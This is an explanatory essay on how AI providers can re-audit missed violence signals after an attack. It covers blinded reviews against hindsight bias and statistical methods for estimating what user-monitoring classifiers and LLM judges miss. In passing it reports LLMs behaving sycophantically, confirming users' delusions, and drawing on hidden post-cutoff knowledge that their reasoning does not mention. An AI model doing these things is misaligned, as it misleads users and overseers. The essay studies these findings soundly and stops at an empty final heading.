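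Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model for decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. They also told the models to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they did not know them. Both instructions moved the answers further from those the models gave without that information. Passing a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of the model worked. Both models are old, and the experiment did not test knowledge of outcomes, but the fix is easy to adopt.

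But a fresh copy's training data may still include the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on events from before and after the end of their training data. It closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contained so much about those events.

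The gap does not seem to come from harder questions. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had an error score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, had 0.204. On events that neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The models trained to reason at length had the larger gaps, yet almost 99% of their written reasoning did not mention later events.

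The Tumbler Ridge attack was widely reported, so the training data of a model trained after February 2026 is likely to include it. Such a model may recognise the Tumbler Ridge account from a few details, even without a name, and its reasoning might not show that it has. A provider can avoid this by using a model whose training data ends before the attack, but that model would be an older and weaker reviewer.

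### A blinded review with comparison accounts

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. In March, a provider bans a man for violent messages and decides not to tell the police. In September, he attacks somebody. The provider takes his transcript as it stood on the day of the March decision and removes his name, the scores and the verdict. It adds transcripts from 20 accounts that had similar flags that spring, cut off at the same stage, whose owners are not known to have harmed anyone. Reviewers who have never seen the case use the March rule to decide which accounts they would refer to the police.

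The reviewers are randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups read the same 21 accounts in random order, but only one group knows which account belongs to the attacker and what he did.

| Reviewers | Account | Share who would refer it |
|---|---|---:|
| Know about the attack | The attacker's | 90% |
| Do not know | The attacker's | 40% |
| Do not know | The 20 others, on average | 25% |

The 50-point gap between the first two rows measures how much knowing the outcome changes the verdict. The text, the rule and the type of reviewer are the same in both rows, so only chance could otherwise explain the gap. The effect combines hindsight bias and outcome bias. To separate them, the provider can first ask both groups for a number, such as the chance of serious violence within a month, and compare their answers. It can then give more reviewers the same agreed risk estimate and ask them only to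 grade the March decision.

The 15-point gap between the second and third rows measures how far the attacker's messages stood out from those of other flagged users at the time. If the blinded reviewers had read only the 20 comparison accounts and not the attacker's, the provider would have to compare 90% with 25% and would conclude that his messages stood out by 65 points. Another drawback of applying the rule this way is that reviewers would refer a quarter of the comparison accounts to the police.

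The provider should publish where the attacker's account ranked as well as the two referral rates, because the average can hide how unusual the account was. If six of the 20 comparison accounts drew more referrals than the attacker's, his was an ordinary bad account that happened to end in an attack. If none did, it was the worst of the group, even at a 40% referral rate. *trajectory-judge* (2026) makes the related point that, unless a test uses matched pairs of transcripts, model reviewers can get credit for finding faults they cannot detect.

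Of the blinded reviewers, 40% favoured a referral and 60% were against it, so the March decision falls within the range of normal judgement, and it would be hard to call the original reviewer careless. But two competent people applying the same rule would often disagree, which is a serious fault in the rule.

This comparison requires more reviewers than a provider might expect. If 8 out of 20 blinded reviewers refer the account, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the 15-point gap might be due to chance. Running one model a hundred times does not solve this, because the runs share the same weaknesses. The reviewers will also guess that something is wrong with at least one account, and may refer more than they would in routine work with a full queue. That affects both blinded rates, so it distorts the gap between them less than it distorts either rate alone.

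When OpenAI said it would now refer Van Rootselaar's first account, the people making that judgment knew the outcome and were applying a newer rule. A version of this design could separate the two influences by giving half the blinded reviewers the June 2025 rule and half the current one. This will get harder once the court releases her conversations, because qualified reviewers who have not read them will be difficult to find and later models will probably have been trained on them.

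### Blaming a decision and improving a rule

Hindsight is also how rules improve. Nobody would study these accounts if they had not ended badly, and a provider should use what it learns from an attack. *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's later introduction to his work, explains that he designed his tasks to separate the bias from the genuine learning that can come from knowing what happened. One of his inspirations was Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

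The reply is right about changing the rule, because the attack is very good evidence about how a change would affect future cases. It is wrong about blame, because whether the March reviewer made a mistake depends on the messages, the rule and the workload in March, and the attack is not evidence about any of them. A provider can tighten its rule, apologise and compensate the victims without finding that anyone broke the old rule. OpenAI's remark that some early alerts could, in hindsight, have led to a quicker response is a sound reason for a new escalation rule, but a poor basis for judging the on-call staff.

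Hindsight bias can also spoil the new rule. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which details mattered once they knew the outcome, and people drafting a rule after an attack will tend to do the same. If the attacker asked about opening hours, a rule that flags questions about opening hours will seem sensible, but it will also flag ordinary tourists. The drafters can take ideas from the incident, but they need to test them on accounts they didn't use to come up with those ideas, including many where no harm followed.

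Providers can also use hindsight as an excuse. If the blinded reviewers in the example had referred the attacker's account 95% of the time and the others 10% of the time, the provider could not blame hindsight for the criticism it received, because people who did not know about the attack would have seen the danger. Objections that staff wrote down before the attack are similarly strong evidence, so providers have good reason to record disagreements at the time and keep them.

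## How to estimate the number of missed signals

To estimate how many accounts contained signals that nobody noticed, a provider has to read some of the conversations that its classifier scored as harmless. A blinded review can't provide this estimate because it only shows whether competent people would have acted on a particular account.

Reading only the flagged conversations lets staff estimate the classifier's positive predictive value but not its recall. Suppose they read 20,000 flagged conversations and find 1,000 true signals. Those 1,000 could be almost every signal in the archive or only one in twelve. To estimate how many signals the classifier missed, staff also have to sample the unflagged conversations.

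### Recall from two samples

The standard method comes from searching large document collections, and Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets it out. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged items and another of the unflagged ones, then scale up the results:

true signals in a pile ≈ size of the pile × (true signals in the sample ÷ size of the sample)

recall ≈ true signals flagged ÷ (true signals flagged + true signals not flagged)

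Suppose a classifier flagged 20,000 of the 10,000,000 conversations in an archive. Staff have read all the flagged conversations and found 1,000 true signals, so only the other 9,980,000 need sampling. They read 5,000 of those at random and find one true signal. That rate implies about 2,000 missed signals and a recall of about 33%.

That estimate rests on a single conversation. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the sample, runs from about 50 missed signals to about 11,100, so recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 95%. Even after reading 5,000 private conversations, the provider can't tell whether its monitoring catches most signals or few of them.

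If the archive contains 2,000 missed signals, a random sample of 5,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and the formula would then give a recall of 100%. Webber warns that small samples can create this false impression, and that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small because a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss. A provider that publishes its recall should therefore publish the interval and the sample size with it.

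The percentage of unflagged conversations that are clean is nearly useless for judging the classifier. Based on the same sample, it is 99.98%, but if the archive contains 3,000 signals in all, it would be 99.97% even if the classifier never flagged anything.

The sample also has to suit the kind of signal. A reviewer who sees one conversation at a time can't find a pattern spread over several. To count such patterns, the provider should draw accounts at random and read each account's conversations together.

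### Sampling by classifier score

A classifier usually produces a score as well as a flag, and true signals are likely to be more common just below the threshold than far below it. Webber explains that dividing the unflagged items into layers improves the estimate when the layers contain different shares of true items. Suppose the provider divides the same 5,000 readings among layers based on score.

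| Part of the archive | Conversations | Read | True signals found | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none needed |
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 800 | 490 to 1,230 |
| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 9,900 |

The provider now knows where to find about 800 missed signals. It could read the rest of the band, or lower the threshold and accept 80,000 more flags, four times as many as it had before. It can also rule out the earlier best case of 95% recall, because even if the band holds only 490 signals, recall is at most about 67%. But the worst case has hardly changed, because recall is still only about 8% if the remaining conversations contain 9,900 signals.

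The figure of 9,900 comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for samples in which no signal is found. If a share *p* of the conversations contain a signal, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so after reading *n* conversations without finding a signal, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 conversations the limit is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 9,900,000 is 9,900.

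To lower that limit to 100 signals, the provider would need to read about 297,000 conversations without finding a signal. At three minutes each, that is about eight years' work for one person, and it would expose mostly innocent conversations to strangers. Even if only 50 signals remained, a sample of that size would have about a 78% chance of including at least one, which would push the limit back above 100.

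Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the low-scoring conversations, which the classifier is most confident contain no signals. There are so many of these conversations that signals too rare to appear in an ordinary sample can still outnumber those the provider caught. Anthropic's wider search left similar uncertainty about the transcripts that its first stage dropped.

A provider can shrink the region somewhat by dividing it on information other than the score, such as whether an account belongs to a previously banned user or whether somebody has complained about it, as Jane Doe and Allan Brooks did by writing to OpenAI. If 40,000 of the low-scoring conversations come from such accounts, finding no signals in a sample of 1,000 would put the upper limit for that group at about 120. The provider would learn very little about the other 9,860,000 conversations, but it would have sampled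 the ones that a court is most likely to ask about later.

Readings from different layers can't simply be added together. The provider in the table found 20 true signals in 5,000 unflagged conversations, or 0.4%. Applying that rate to the whole unflagged pile would give about 40,000 missed signals, fifty times the 800 in the table. This figure is too high because 2,000 of the 5,000 conversations came from a small band chosen for its high rate of signals.

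*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a plan for labelling expressions of grievance in text, warns that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of flagged and unflagged sentences "estimates no well-defined quantity". It proposes basing claims about the population on a plain random sample, or weighting each group by its real size. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real chat logs, keeps two samples apart for the same reason. Its proportional sample contained only 40 messages of the kind the researchers needed, so they searched for 364 more, which they use for comparisons but never to estimate rates.

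### Versions of the method in other fields

In a large lawsuit, one side may search millions of files for relevant material, and the other side wants to know what the search missed. Lawyers have argued over this for years. The files the search didn't select are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion.

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the two sides agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about whether to check the null set, the documents that the keywords didn't match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that reading a random sample of those documents was reasonable and proportionate. The drug's maker had objected to the expense but gave no evidence of how much it would cost.

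The plaintiffs in that case wanted 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that this customary request means a random sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the profession. A sample of that size is adequate when several percent of the documents matter. In the invented archive, however, two percentage points is about 200,000 conversations, and even if reviewers found no missed signals in a sample of 2,399, the archive could still contain about 12,500. A provider that used the legal standard could therefore meet it even if its monitoring was very poor.

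The same district court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) is a better model. It requires samples from three piles when software has helped with the review:

- 500 documents that the review found relevant
- 500 that a person read and judged irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody read them

A lawyer who knows the subject then reads all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which pile each one came from or what the earlier reviewer decided. Reviewers who know they are reading the leftovers may expect to find nothing, and mixing the samples removes that expectation.

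A provider could copy this almost directly, with dismissed flags as the middle pile. So far we have assumed that staff judged all 20,000 flags in the invented archive correctly, including the 19,000 they dismissed. If a blinded reader finds five true signals in a random 500 of the dismissed flags, staff probably dismissed about 190 true signals. Those would count as missed signals even though the classifier flagged them, and sampling the unflagged pile would not find them. ACEDS, a trade association for specialists in electronic evidence, likewise criticizes legal teams that sample only the null set, because this can overstate recall.

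Under the chicken order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. An email missed in an antitrust case may only repeat information found in many others. Because a missed threat may be the only one, a provider has no good reason to adopt 70% as its target.

Banks use a narrower test. Their software raises an alert for staff to review when a transaction looks like money laundering. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, lists below-the-line testing among the common ways to set the alert threshold. In this test, staff investigate a sample of transactions that fell just short of an alert. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high.

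U.S. Bank's case shows that a bad result from such a test can tempt an organization to stop testing. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN (2018), found that the bank had capped the number of alerts its system would generate. According to Ncontracts, a compliance company, the bank tested a sample of transactions just below the limits in November 2011 and found that half should have led to a report. Employees recommended lower thresholds, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012. FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty and said the bank had capped alerts rather than invest in investigating them.

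An AI provider would face the same temptation, since every such sample creates a written record of what the monitoring missed. A below-the-line test also covers only the band near the threshold. In the hypothetical archive, it would find the 800 signals in that band and leave the other 9,900,000 conversations unexamined.

Unlike chatbot providers, hospitals face harm that is common but that staff rarely report. According to *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, evaluations have found that voluntary reporting picks up only 2% to 8% of cases. With the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers instead scan a random sample of patient records for triggers, which are clues such as an order for an antidote. They read closely around each trigger to decide whether treatment harmed the patient, and a physician confirms the result.

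*Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes the tool's use in Sicily, where 71 teams reviewed 14,706 randomly chosen records. They found at least one trigger in 37.9% of the records and at least one harmful event in 6.6%. At that rate, about 20,000 of the island's 300,000 hospital patients would experience a harmful event each year. Random sampling works well here because about one record in fifteen contains a harmful event.

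Reviewing a small random sample would work far less well for threats in chat logs than it does for hospital records. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records a month for four years. At that pace, a provider looking for a signal that occurs once in 5,000 conversations would wait about 21 years, on average, to find the first one. Providers can, however, borrow the hospitals' two-step reading, in which a quick scan for clues, or triggers, picks out what a person reads closely. But the scan misses any harm that leaves no trigger. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes that record review is widely accepted as the gold standard, yet one method may miss an event that another identifies.

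### Capture-recapture

Disagreement between two methods can itself help to estimate what both missed. Biologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Two detectors that search the same archive independently allow the same calculation:

total true signals ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

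Suppose detector A finds 600 true signals and detector B finds 500, with 300 in common. The estimated total is 1,000. Together the detectors found 800 different signals, so both missed about 200. People have to confirm the hits first, because false alarms raised by only one detector would inflate the estimate.

METR's check on OpenAI's transcripts relied on similar reasoning, with the message board as the independent catch.

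*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides numbers for a small example, although it does not use them this way. Two people independently looked for defects in the same 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. If all the flags were correct, the formula gives a total of about 17 conversations with defects. The two people found 16 between them, so they would have missed about one.

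The formula assumes that the detectors work independently and that every signal is equally easy to find. When some signals are hard for both detectors to find, the estimate comes out too low. That is likely here, because both people worked from the same written guide and could easily have missed a type of defect it did not describe.

In an invented set of 1,000 signals, half are explicit threats, and each detector finds 80% of those. The other half are veiled, and each detector finds only 10%. Within each half, the detectors make their mistakes independently.

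| Kind of signal | Actual number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Veiled | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 325 |

For the bottom row, the formula gives 450 × 450 ÷ 325, or about 623 signals. The detectors found 575 between them, so the formula implies that they missed 48, but they actually missed 425. The overlap is large only because both detectors are good at the easy cases.

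Applying the formula to each half separately gives the right answer, 500 and 500. A provider can do this only if it can tell the two kinds apart. Even then, the estimate for veiled threats would depend on just five shared hits. The provider also can't create a separate row for a kind of signal that neither detector has ever found.

Two AI models given the same written policy will probably miss many of the same signals, so their agreement is weak evidence that few remain. A complaint from a former partner or a request from the police is a better second source because it doesn't depend on a classifier's output. It still isn't fully independent, since someone who makes explicit threats to a chatbot may also make them to people, who then complain. The estimate can also be far too high if the two detectors share few hits for an unrelated reason, such as one working mainly in English and the other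 mainly in French.

A provider that uses several detectors can apply Chao's estimator to estimate how many signals they all missed. The estimate is the square of the number of signals found by exactly one detector, divided by twice the number found by exactly two. If 120 signals turned up once and 60 turned up twice, about 120 more remain. When some signals are harder to find than others, the estimate is better treated as a minimum. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the method to a committee of classifiers that search for relevant documents. The estimates swing drastically at first and settle down once several classifiers have found the same documents. A provider with only a handful of confirmed signals would still get unstable estimates.

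### When the reader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that readers judge each conversation correctly. Errors matter a great deal when there are few hits. In the first sample from the invented archive, one true signal in 5,000 readings led to an estimate of 2,000 missed ones, so a single wrong label could have created that estimate or reduced it to zero. Checking every hit twice takes little time because there are so few, but it doesn't catch signals that the reader overlooked. If readers recognise only 80% of true signals, 3,000 readings that find none are consistent with up to about 12,400 misses in the low-scoring region, instead of 9,900.

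Since people can't read millions of conversations, a provider will probably have a model do it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a model's count with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true signals that the model marks. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unmarked. The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms expected if there were no true signals, and the bottom adjusts for both kinds of model error. People have to estimate both rates beforehand by labelling a calibration set, a group of conversations that the model also judges.

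Suppose a model reads all 9,980,000 unflagged conversations, which contain 2,000 true signals. It catches 90% of them and wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000. It therefore marks 1,800 true signals and 9,978 harmless conversations, for a total of 11,778, almost six times the real number. Lee and colleagues show more generally that an imperfect judge overstates a rate when the true rate is low.

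The Rogan-Gladen formula brings the count back to 2,000 if the false-positive rate really is 0.10%. The table shows how the estimate changes when the true rate differs slightly from the 0.10% the provider assumes.

| Actual false-positive rate | Conversations marked | Missed signals after correction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.08% | 9,782 | less than zero |
| 0.10% | 11,778 | 2,000 |
| 0.12% | 13,774 | 4,220 |

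An error of two hundredths of a percentage point in the false-positive rate is enough to double the estimate or produce an impossible one. To measure the rate that precisely, people would have to label about 96,000 harmless conversations. The provider needs those labels before it can trust the corrected count, so the correction doesn't remove the need to read conversations.

The published applications measure things that are much more common than missed signals. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration items produce an interval just under ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful for a model's test score, but ten percentage points of the invented archive is a million conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model judge with a specificity of 96.8%, and sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judge marks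 fewer than 3.2% of items. A judge with that specificity would wrongly mark about 319,000 of the unflagged conversations.

The correction also fails if the monitor marks nothing. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 test conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects but the ordering agent's automated quality gate reported no failures. The formula has no marks to scale up, so it cannot recover any of the 23. The gate failed conversations only for crashes and a few fixed checks, so its count of zero did not measure their quality. Catching none of 23 known defects is still compatible with a recall of up to 13%, by the rule of three.

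Error rates measured on one set of texts may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Reusing one calibration set for two models led to a corrected comparison that ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A provider that calibrates its judge on flagged conversations, which are full of violent language, shouldn't assume the same error rates for conversations about homework and recipes.

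When signals are rare, it works better to have the model read every conversation and have people check a random sample of those it marked. In the example, people who read 1,000 of the 11,778 marked conversations would expect to find about 153 true signals. That gives an estimate of 1,800 true signals, with a range of roughly 1,500 to 2,100. This method doesn't require knowing the model's false-positive rate, because people remove the false alarms themselves. The estimate is a minimum because it omits the 200 signals the model missed, but it is fairly precise for only 1,000 readings.

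### A count in five million police reports

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used this division of labour to count the Texas crash reports from 2017 to 2025 that mentioned a pregnant person. A word search flagged 6,840 of the 5,018,079 reports that were long enough to use, and a model confirmed 5,333 of those flagged.

To find out what the word search had missed, the researchers had the model read a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports. It marked 45, fewer than one in 11,000. People checked 42 of those and confirmed 14, so two-thirds of the checked marks were false even though the model almost never marked a harmless report. The human check lowered the estimate of missed reports in the whole archive from about 450 to about 148, for a recall of 97.3%.

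Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the reports flagged by the word search, about 78% of which actually mentioned a relevant pregnancy. They consider the correction invalid for the whole archive, where only about one report in 1,000 does. They did not use capture-recapture because they had only one source. According to an earlier review they cite, the capture-recapture assumptions most likely to fail are independence and equal catchability.

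The model could also have missed pregnancies among the reports it did not flag. People read 1,446 of these reports, including all those it scored at 0.10 or above, and found no pregnancies, though they could not classify one report. Among reports where the model's score indicated any uncertainty, this limits the misses to about 133 in the whole archive.

The other 456,920 reports all had the model's lowest score. The researchers concluded that a random sample of any practical size would give no useful bound on the number of misses there. The 9,900,000 low-scoring conversations in the invented archive present the same difficulty. The researchers searched those 456,920 reports for 27 further terms, such as "prenatal" and "midwife". Two reports matched, and neither described a pregnancy. To test how much the lowest-scoring reports could matter, they also halved the model's assumed sensitivity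 among the unflagged reports, which doubled the estimated misses from 148 to 296.

A provider could copy nearly all of this method, but the final word search would be much less effective on chat logs. A police officer who mentions a pregnancy will almost always use one of a few dozen words, whereas somebody planning an attack can describe it without using any particular word. The provider would therefore have to report the number of missed signals among low-scoring conversations as a range, and the upper end would be uncomfortably high.

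The recall of 97.3% also applies only to pregnancies that officers wrote down. Rafe and Das estimate from birth statistics that the reports mention only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected in these crashes. Similarly, a provider's recall covers only the signals that people typed, so a provider could catch every one and still miss an attacker who never mentioned the plan to a chatbot.

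## How common the same signals are among people who do no harm

A provider that found every signal in its archive still would not know how well each one predicts harm without knowing how often harmless users write the same things. OpenAI says some people ask about violence because of the news, because they are frightened or angry, or because they are writing fiction. Providers have published a few measurements across all their users, mostly about distress and delusion.

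### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes estimates for three kinds of sign.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit, including suicidal thoughts) |
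| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026), so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time staff to spend ten minutes reading each of those accounts, and that is for suicide risk alone. Showing all 1.2 million people a crisis line number costs almost nothing.

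OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each sign, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and used an automated system to find matching conversations in live traffic. It calls the results initial estimates that may "change materially". Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is very rare. They could also inflate its own estimates. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% with no real cases, which is most of the 0.07% in the first row. In its post, OpenAI does not report the classifiers' error rates or whether the estimates allow for them. The classifiers will also have missed people. For example, the weekly figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who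 only hinted at a plan.

The post also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of these estimates, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users showed signs of illness. With only two possible answers, people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement is modest even for the task the clinicians did.

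A weekly rate also understates how many users eventually show a sign. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year would be about 0.15% if the same people showed them every week, but almost 8% if different people did each week. A re-auditor who finds one alarming conversation in eight months of an attacker's chats should therefore compare it with eight months of other people's chats, but no provider appears to have published a rate for a period that long.

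### Severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads users into false beliefs or takes over their moral judgements or personal decisions. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

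The most common severe problem was a risk that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Sharma and colleagues think that rate is probably too low, because they could detect such actions only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation.

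These figures count conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the severe cases.

The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the second model never rated the rest. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts the two as agreeing even when the model rates a conversation severe and a person rates it moderate. Privacy restrictions limited the team to single conversations, so they could not see a belief grow over several weeks of separate chats.

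The rates depend heavily on what people were talking about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of the traffic, so a sign can look rare among all users largely because so many of them are writing code. If a jealous man's chats contain the sign, a re-auditor should also check how common it is among other people who discuss their relationships.

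The rates may also change over time. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The team could not determine why, but the people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more. Either way, a rate measured in one December may not match what was normal a year earlier, when someone else wrote a worrying message.

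The study is of little use for violence. The researchers screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they did not think a chatbot should empower people to do harm. OpenAI's three estimates do not cover threats to others either. No provider appears to have published the share of its users who write about wanting to hurt someone, which is the most important figure for re-auditing a case like Tumbler Ridge.

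### What the referral total leaves out

OpenAI has published a number only for the last step in handling threats to other people, the more than 200 referrals it made in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say in its 30 October announcement which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. OpenAI also left out the number of accounts it had banned, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

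To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the classifiers flagged, how many of those the staff reviewed, how many referrals concerned real threats, and how many were false alarms. Without those figures, they can't tell whether the 200 referrals came from 400 reviewed cases, with police confirming 150 of the referrals, or from 400,000 flags, with police confirming five, which would mean 39 wrong referrals for every right one. A rise in the total next year may reflect OpenAI's looser referral criteria rather than an increase in threats.

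OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man's lawyer denies his guilt. According to that report, the authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August, so they must have arrested him around 20 June. If those dates are right, OpenAI made the referral before the third quarter began, so it is not one of the 200.

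For the first half of 2026, OpenAI publishes exact counts of government requests for the content of users' accounts (146), emergency requests (28), and its child-safety reports. It could presumably count its referrals and reviews just as precisely.

The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, may fill some of the gaps. It will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has committed only to sharing "meaningful findings", and Rijo observes that this lets the company decide what is meaningful.

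### How often attackers disclose their plans

Threat assessment researchers call it leakage when someone tells a third party that they intend to harm a target. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used public records to study 170 people who committed mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found leakage in 79 cases (46.5%). Only 35 of the 170, about one in five, had specifically threatened a shooting. The others who leaked had talked about violence more generally. Leakage was much more common among the young, and 12 of the 13 people who attacked primary or secondary schools had leaked. Earlier, smaller studies of different groups of attackers found rates of 58% to 87%.

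Some of the 170 may have disclosed their plans without the disclosure reaching the public record, so the true share could be higher. But the people coding the records knew that all 170 had gone on to kill, so they may have counted remarks that nobody would have found alarming at the time. The figures are also a weak guide to chatbots. Of the 79 who leaked, 52 did so in person and only ten online, and the data end in 2019. People may disclose more to a chatbot than to a colleague, or less.

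A disclosure can also come too late to be useful. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* concludes that the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 leaked his intent only in his final post, about a minute before the attack. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on killings by partners, describes a related concept, leaking, which counts only behaviour that others could observe in time to intervene. It is otherwise broader than leakage, including preparations and an interest in earlier attacks. More attackers will meet this broader definition, but so will many people who do no harm, such as crime novelists.

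### How often violence follows a threat

Studies that start from attackers cannot show what share of all threats lead to violence, as James, Farnham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threats to public figures and association with approach*. Schools come closer to measuring this because their threat-assessment teams also record the cases that don't end in violence.

*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,126 cases from Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them (10.9%), but only 38 cases, about one in 370 of the total, involved a serious injury. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, describes a study of 166 schools in five states with similar results. Students attempted violence in 234 cases, about 10% of the total, and seriously injured someone in seven cases. NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department,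 reports that about 97% of threats in Virginia ended without an attempt and none ended in serious injury.

The schools had usually stepped in, so these rates may be lower than they would have been otherwise. Somebody had also been worried enough to report each case, so the cases are more like a provider's reviewed flags than its ordinary traffic. Assessment does seem to pick out the riskier cases to some extent. In the studies that CNA cites, students attempted an attack in about 30% of the cases that teams had classed as very serious, roughly three times the overall rate.

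The evidence on people who write to public figures is more confusing. Attacks are so rare that researchers usually count attempts to approach the target instead. James and colleagues review a study by Scalora and colleagues of 4,387 US Capitol Police files on people who had troubling contact with members of Congress or their staff. Of those who approached, 21.5% had made a threat beforehand, compared with roughly 35% of the others, so a threat made an approach look less likely. But of those whose approaches were violent, 42% had made a threat. Some people had approached without writing first, which would lower the rate of threats among those who approached.

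In a study of 126 cases, James and colleagues found that certain kinds of threat were associated with a later approach among people with a grievance, but not among people seeking a relationship. When they combined people with different motives, the association disappeared. A provider that measured a single rate for all threats could likewise miss the association and discard a sign that works well for one group.

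### One attacker among 12,500 people

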